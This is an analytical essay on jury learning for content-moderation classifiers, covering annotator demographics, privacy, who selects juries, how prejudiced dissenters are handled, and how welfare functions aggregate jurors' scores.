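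Demographic groups are more clearly useful for checking results, which requires only that the groups differ on average. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a test of whether a language model can replace human annotators. On the DICES dataset, four models passed when the researchers compared them with panels drawn from all annotators, but only one passed when it had to match each of 13 demographic groups. Two of the others failed only for Latinx annotators, and narrowly. The overall comparison missed this mismatch because it averaged across groups. Choosing panels for the variety of their labels would not have replaced the group comparison, because an unusual label may be a minority view or a mistake.

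### From a rating to a value

Even a perfect prediction of someone's rating would not reveal the value behind it. Two jurors may both call a comment toxic, one because it demeans immigrants and the other because it contains swearing. They might disagree about a comment that demeans immigrants without swearing.

Of the survey questions that Fleisig and colleagues used, the closest to a value was whether toxic posts are a problem. A model given only the rater's answer to this question had a mean absolute error of 0.87. The error was 0.88 for a model given only the rater's race and also 0.88 for a model given no information about the rater, so neither the answer nor race helped much alone. Models given only gender, education or political leaning had errors of about 1.0, worse than with no information. A model can in principle ignore useless information, so those higher errors may reflect difficulties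 in training more than the attributes themselves.

Combining a person's race, their opinion on toxic posts and the types of social media they use gave an MAE of 0.79, as good as the full set of demographics. Adding the survey answers to the demographics cut the error from 0.79 to 0.69, which suggests that demographics don't fully capture people's outlooks. The size of this gain is uncertain because the model probably recognised individuals. Still, the evidence favours asking people what they think over inferring it from their group, and jury learning allows this if the dataset records the answers.

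Another defence of demographic seats does not depend on prediction. Gupta and colleagues argue that a targeted group's view may deserve priority because its members have more at stake, or know more about the harm from experience. If the reason is stake, Black jurors belong on a case about anti-Black abuse whether or not they agree with each other. But a practitioner who relies on this argument has to accept whatever verdict those jurors give, and cannot use it to justify seating them in order to get a particular answer.

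### The price of knowing people one by one

Modelling individuals requires a record of each person's judgements, and small groups quickly run short of annotators. The test data in *Jury Learning* included 9,087 White annotators, 424 Hispanic annotators and 54 Hispanic conservative men. Those 54 could fill only four juries of twelve without anyone serving twice. When too few annotators match a selection, the software blocks it and prompts the practitioner to collect more data.

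That shifts the burden onto minorities. For Hispanic annotators to supply as many labels in total as the White annotators in the test data, each would have to rate about 21 times as many comments. The developer could recruit more Hispanic annotators instead, but either way a small community does a disproportionate share of the work, which consists of reading abuse that is often about them. Modelling groups instead of individuals doesn't remove the shortage of annotators. Gupta and colleagues left Middle Eastern, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators out of one of their datasets because some pairings of annotator and target had too few ratings.

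Small numbers also endanger privacy. Gordon and colleagues point out that sexual orientation, for example, may matter for composing a jury but is highly private, and that an attacker might recover it by linking records. They say that how to balance annotators' privacy against the benefits of using demographics is an open question. They suggest warning annotators of the risk and investigating differential privacy, a family of techniques that add random noise so that a system's output reveals little about any one person. *Beyond Demographics* makes the problem harder, because in its experiment with unique profiles, a description helped the model most when it singled someone out. Fleisig and colleagues add that in countries that persecute a group, its members may be unable to identify themselves safely at all.

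One way to reduce the privacy risk is to ask annotators fewer questions. The version of Fleisig and colleagues' model that used three questions performed as well as the version that used full demographics. An average of 31 annotators shared each possible combination of answers, but the numbers varied widely, so people with rare combinations would still be at risk of being identified.

Gordon limits the cost by reusing data, since jury learning can produce many classifiers from one dataset. The only extra information it needs is whatever the practitioner wants to select jurors by, which a short survey can gather when annotators start work. Each additional jury is therefore cheap, but the original labels still have to be paid for, and practitioners can't select people who never took part. All the annotators in Gordon's dataset lived in the United States, so a forum in Mexico that wanted Hispanic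 jurors would get U.S. residents.

The *Roadmap*, which Gordon co-wrote, suggests grouping people by their characteristics. This reduces the data needed from each person, but it brings back the problem of using characteristics as proxies for values. A reward model trained for a whole group comes close to the single representative voice that Gordon and his colleagues rejected in 2022.

Asking a language model to play members of each group is cheaper still, but it relies entirely on demographics as a proxy for values. The DEM-MoE paper gave four models demographic descriptions and had them rate texts as those people would. The best model's mean absolute error on toxicity was 0.93, compared with 1.05 for always guessing the average rating. On politeness its error was also 0.93, but guessing the average did better, at 0.85. Adding such artificial ratings to the training data helped with offensiveness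 and safety, but not with judging how doctors talk to patients. That task depends heavily on personal experience, and the paper advises against ever substituting artificial ratings for diverse human judgements on such tasks.

Other ways to reduce the labelling needed start from people's own judgements. Gordon and his colleagues hoped that later work would identify the different perspectives in a dataset without demographic information, and *Beyond Majority Voting* does something similar by grouping annotators who tend to agree. In *End-User Audits* (2022), Lam, Gordon and colleagues predict a person's judgements from a few labels they provide. With such a method, someone outside the dataset could join the pool of jurors by rating a handful of comments, without disclosing their race or sexual orientation.

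## Who selects the jury, and which minority views should count?

Someone can join the pool of jurors by rating a few comments, but somebody else decides who serves on the jury. That choice can determine the verdict when a comment is contested.

### Two seats can reverse a verdict

Suppose a model predicts that members of group A would give a comment an average toxicity rating of 0.5, and members of group B would give it 1.3. The platform removes comments that score 1 or higher.

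| Seats for group A | Seats for group B | Jury's average | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0.90 | stays up |
| 5 | 7 | 0.97 | stays up |
| 4 | 8 | 1.03 | removed |

Each seat that passes from A to B adds about 0.07 to the average, so moving two seats is enough to remove the comment. Gordon and colleagues call the third jury a *counterfactual jury*: the one that reverses the verdict with the smallest change to the seats. Their software finds it by minimising

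Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²,

where *p*ₖ is the number of seats that group *k* holds now and *q*ₖ the number it would hold on the new jury. The new jury must have the same size and reach the opposite verdict. In the example the sum is 2² + 2² = 8. Squaring the differences favours spreading a change over several groups. If a third group without seats also had a predicted rating of 1.3, the software would give one of A's two lost seats to B and the other to the newcomers, for a sum of only 6.

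A person whose comment was removed could learn from this search how narrow the decision was. But a practitioner who dislikes a verdict could use it to find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse it. This isn't always possible. If every group's predicted rating is below 1, no division of seats will raise the average above 1. A fixed jury also rules on every comment, so changing it to save one comment affects others. This second limit is weaker if the jury's composition varies by topic, as jury learning allows.

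### What sixteen moderators chose

Gordon and colleagues recruited 18 moderators of online communities, mostly on Discord, to see whom they would choose as jurors. Each moderator read sample comments from a fictional platform and filled a twelve-seat jury by gender, race and political affiliation. The researchers analysed 16 of the juries and left out two because the moderators had used "Other" to mean "anyone".

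The annotators in the original data were 74% White. On the moderators' juries, non-White jurors held about three quarters of the seats, 2.9 times their share of the annotators, and the non-binary share was 31.5 times as high. The form may have contributed to this, because it listed seven options for race and four for gender, and a moderator who wanted to be fair could easily have given each option a seat or two. The average jury included 5.7 of the seven racial categories.

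Thirteen of the moderators said they aimed for diversity, equal representation or fairness, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted. Three considered whether a group was likely to recognise as toxic what other groups find toxic, so they were choosing jurors partly by their expected votes.

On average, these juries reversed 13.6% of a standard classifier's decisions. The reversals tended to involve divisive comments. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed 46.4% of the time about a comment whose label was reversed, compared with 37.2% for the rest. The reversed decisions are not necessarily better, since there is no agreed answer to check them against.

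The moderators in the study took part willingly, and their choices had no real consequences. A company with advertisers and a legal department might choose differently. Gordon and colleagues also repeated the exercise with ordinary platform users and asked people how legitimate they found each kind of algorithm. But opinions about a fictional platform are a poor guide to whether people would accept a jury that had just removed their own comment.

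### The power to choose

A company that deploys jury learning chooses the jurors, decides which comments they see and can overrule the result. It keeps all these powers even when it chooses the jurors openly.

Even a well-meaning practitioner may choose jurors badly. Fleisig and colleagues objected in 2023 that someone without the relevant background may not recognise which group a comment targets, and may favour jurors who confirm their existing opinion. Their system predicts annotators' ratings, uses a second model to identify the targeted group, and then consults the predicted ratings for that group's members. This removes the practitioner's discretion over individual comments, but the system's designers have already decided that the targeted group should judge, and the second model can misidentify the group.

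Gordon had conceded part of the objection earlier, when he accepted in a VentureBeat interview about the 2022 paper that a malicious or careless developer could leave out under-represented voices. He argued that developers make this choice anyway, and that they should make it "explicitly and carefully" rather than by accident. That is a good answer to someone who prefers majority vote, but it doesn't address the objection that people other than developers should do the choosing.

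In the 2022 paper, Gordon and colleagues go further towards meeting this criticism. They propose that organisations disclose the composition of their juries to the people affected and let the public experiment with the software to see how other juries would rule. They compare the resulting debate to a *Batson challenge*, in which one side in an American trial objects that the other removed a juror for an impermissible reason, such as race. They also suggest letting stakeholders help select the jury. In their example, the founder of a news-sharing site invites members to try out juries and agree on one.

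Only the last of these proposals lets anyone other than the founder choose, and the founder still decides whether to hold the process and whom to invite. The courtroom comparison also leaves out the judge, who rules on a Batson challenge and can enforce the ruling. A platform would be ruling on complaints about its own jury unless it gave that authority to an outsider. It would also need new grounds for complaint, because jury learning lets practitioners choose jurors by race on purpose.

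Gordon and colleagues don't claim to have solved this problem. They think jury learning is unlikely to greatly change who holds power on a platform, and they warn that companies could use it to avoid taking a position on policy and to evade blame for moderation decisions. They leave open who controls the tool, when a case needs a new jury, and how much weight a verdict should carry relative to a human moderator's opinion. They insist that the company remains responsible for what its classifier does, but the method provides no way to hold it accountable. Blaming the jurors would be especially unfair, since their votes are predicted for comments they never saw.

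Later criticism has focused on this gap between being represented and having a say. Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes *outcome pluralism*, where a system's outputs reflect diverse views, from *procedural pluralism*, where the people affected have authority over the system's categories, how it combines judgements and how it is revised. Documentation makes disclosure more systematic, but disclosure alone doesn't give those people authority.

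One of Mushkani's examples is a project to generate images of inclusive public spaces. Participants, working with 30 community organisations over two years, produced 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria. Majority voting then turned their judgements into simple preferences between pairs of images. People favoured the resulting model over the original more often than not, but many comparisons were neutral, which may have meant that the image lacked evidence or that its merits balanced out. The example, from Mushkani's own earlier work, illustrates the problem but does not show how common it is.

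By Mushkani's standard, simplifying people's judgements is acceptable if the system has a limited scope, its designers document their reasons and keep a record of dissent, and the people affected can revise or appeal the categories. Jury learning preserves dissent by keeping each annotator's view separate, but it offers no right of appeal. A practitioner can pick individual annotators, but can fill a jury seat by group only if the dataset's makers chose to record the characteristic that defines the group.

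Two alternatives would leave the company less discretion. Sorensen and colleagues, Gordon among them, suggest using established social science methods to assemble a representative jury. The company would then choose a population instead of individual seats, although a jury that mirrors a population also reproduces its majorities. Alternatively, companies could let users choose their own juries, an option Gordon mentioned to VentureBeat. That could work for a filter on one reader's screen, but less well for deciding whether a comment stays up for everyone. Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues add in *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) that personalisation can support misinformation a user already believes, which leaves the hard question of when to allow it.

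Gordon's replies in the paper and the interview predate all of these criticisms. In the December 2025 tutorial by Shen and colleagues, he again said the goal was to make juries "explicit, visible, changeable". He also presented newer work that asks the public directly. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour. Respondents largely agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted changes where they didn't. This gives the public more influence than a jury of predicted votes, because people answer for themselves. But OpenAI ran the survey and revised its own document, so in Mushkani's terms the public's role was advisory.

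### When the dissenter is prejudiced

Suppose that a fair process did choose the jury. It would still have to decide which dissenting views deserve a seat. The case for giving dissent more weight has three steps:

1. Disagreement among annotators carries information.
2. Majority vote erases that information.
3. A system should therefore give dissenting annotators more weight.

The first two steps are well supported, but the third doesn't follow from them. A dissenting label may carry information about the comment, or only about the person who gave it. For example, most annotators might call a post toxic because it is written in African American English, while one who speaks the dialect disagrees. Most might also call a second post toxic because it insults Black people, while one who dislikes Black people disagrees. The dataset would record both dissents as a single "not toxic" label against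 a majority. The first dissenter has experience that the majority overlooked and the second is prejudiced, so the argument needs a way to tell them apart.

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) found evidence of the second kind of dissenter in *Annotators with Attitudes*. They asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts and complete questionnaires about their attitudes. One questionnaire measured racist beliefs, such as denying that racial inequality exists. People who scored higher on it rated anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.57, which corresponds to about a third of the variation between people's ratings. A second study, with 571 posts and 173 raters, found the same tendency.

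The raters' own race mattered much less. In the first study, Black participants rated the offensiveness of the anti-Black posts 3.85 out of 5 and White participants rated it 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found the posts. Selecting jurors by race would therefore be a poor way to keep this prejudice off a jury.

Sap and colleagues also report that people with racist beliefs were more likely to consider African American English toxic. The evidence for this is weaker. In the first study the correlation was only 0.09, and it appeared in ratings of racism but not of offensiveness. In the second, the link with offensiveness narrowly missed statistical significance.

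An annotator's distance from the majority is not a reliable sign of prejudice. Fleisig and colleagues explained in 2024 that an annotator whose labels lie far from the average is biased in the statistical sense, but may simply know more about the community concerned, in which case the average may be the prejudiced judgement. Disagreeing with the majority doesn't prove insight either, as the results on racist beliefs show.

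In the same paper, Fleisig and colleagues criticise researchers who want to preserve disagreement for seldom saying which disagreements they would accept. Annotators can reasonably label a painting of a bird "bird" or "painting", but not "cat". Such limits are much harder to set for hate speech, and the people affected can hardly contest unfair limits that nobody has stated. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state any such limits when they design the labelling task. They also count lived experience as a kind of expertise, which gives the dialect speaker in the example a claim to extra weight that the prejudiced annotator lacks.

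Questionnaires could provide part of the missing test. Sap and colleagues used one-question versions of their scales in the second study and recommend that dataset makers report annotators' attitudes. A practitioner using jury learning could then exclude anyone who scored above a cut-off for racist beliefs. But someone would have to choose the scale and the cut-off, and annotators who knew that an honest answer would keep them off the jury could lie.

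Asking jurors for reasons is more promising. Gordon told VentureBeat that he and his colleagues were considering letting jurors explain their decisions, and *CoVal*, the 2026 study by Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, asks people to write down what makes a chatbot's answer good. A juror who explains that a phrase is ordinary speech in her family gives other people something to assess. But in jury learning, the software would have to predict jurors' reasons as well as their ratings, and attributing an invented reason to a real person could misrepresent them more seriously than a wrong rating would.

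### Someone has to draw the limit

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that if a practitioner selects racist jurors, deliberately or not, the resulting model will be racist. They describe jury learning as a form of procedural justice, meaning that they defend the process but do not guarantee fair outcomes. They argue that choosing the right people is often better than correcting a model's decisions afterwards, and that practitioners can recruit, train and socialise annotators to get the jury they want.

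This makes the defence depend almost entirely on selection, which one party may control alone. Training annotators can also remove the disagreement that the method was meant to preserve, if a practitioner trains them until they judge as the practitioner would.

The 2024 *Roadmap* restricts a model that presents a range of answers to "reasonable" ones. Sorensen and colleagues would also consider barring a model from adopting certain perspectives, such as hate speech, but admit that a list of barred perspectives may be subjective or arbitrary. They concede that a model matched to a population will repeat that population's common opinions, even harmful ones, and suggest restricting it to reasonable answers too.

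That limit excludes less than it seems to, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if a significant share of the population agrees with it. Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, cite a UNICEF estimate that about 30% of adults worldwide think physical punishment is necessary to raise a child properly. A view that widespread counts as reasonable under this definition. Sorensen and colleagues allow further restrictions from above, such as for safety, and only a restriction of that kind would exclude it. Someone has to write those restrictions, so deciding who sets the jury's limits raises the same problem as deciding who selects the jury. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about pluralistic methods generally, which either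 define which perspectives are "in bounds" or follow apparent public opinion.

Kazeev and Phan recognise that the *Roadmap* contains such limits but object that the field treats them as secondary. They want developers to state a minimum standard openly and put it first. They think an AI system should aim to be competent while staying accurate, honest and respectful of the rule of law, and should adapt to people's values only where these requirements are not at stake. They respond to the objection that this is undemocratic by arguing that a fair process can still produce bad norms. They add that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever annotators the budget covered.

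Kazeev and Phan's standard would settle some cases, such as a chatbot that helps a user pay a bribe, but it helps little with the comments for which Gordon and his colleagues designed jury learning. A juror who finds a racist joke harmless need not have stated a false fact, lied or broken a law. Kazeev and Phan count more than 130 jurisdictions where corporal punishment at home is legal, so the case against endorsing it would have to rest on evidence of harm to children. They propose publishing each version of the standard and letting affected communities, researchers and regulators challenge it, but somebody must still rule on the challenges. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) argues that some decisions, such as a shared safety policy, cannot preserve every disagreement indefinitely, and that their legitimacy depends on the procedure that settles them.

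Returning to majority vote would not avoid the problem, because majorities can be prejudiced too, and systems trained on their labels can reproduce that prejudice. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective's toxicity scores for anti-Black posts correlated more strongly with the racism ratings given by participants who held more racist beliefs (0.29) than with those given by participants who held fewer (0.17). The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they call the comparison a pilot, but it is still a reason to doubt that a conventional classifier is a neutral alternative to a chosen jury.

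The welfare function, the rule that combines the jurors' scores, determines how much damage one prejudiced juror can do. Suppose eleven jurors give a chatbot's story about a gay couple 0.9 out of 1, and the twelfth gives it 0 because he objects to gay couples. All twelve give a blander story 0.4. Under a plain average, the first story wins by 0.83 to 0.4. The worst-off rule, which ranks each story by its lowest score, puts the second story ahead by 0.4 to 0, so the twelfth juror has a veto. The result would be the same if his zero came from a well-founded fear of harm.

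In the *Roadmap*'s family of rules, this veto applies at α = 1 and every higher value, not only at the extreme setting. At α = 1, the rule multiplies the jurors' scores and then takes the root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Designers who want to protect a badly treated minority therefore need to examine why a juror is dissatisfied before they choose a high α.

Jury learning takes a plain average of the jurors' scores, which limits the effect of any one juror. On its scale from 0 to 4, one juror in twelve can move the jury's score by at most a third of a point, enough to change the outcome only for comments near the threshold. This protection weakens with each additional seat the practitioner gives to people who share a prejudice.
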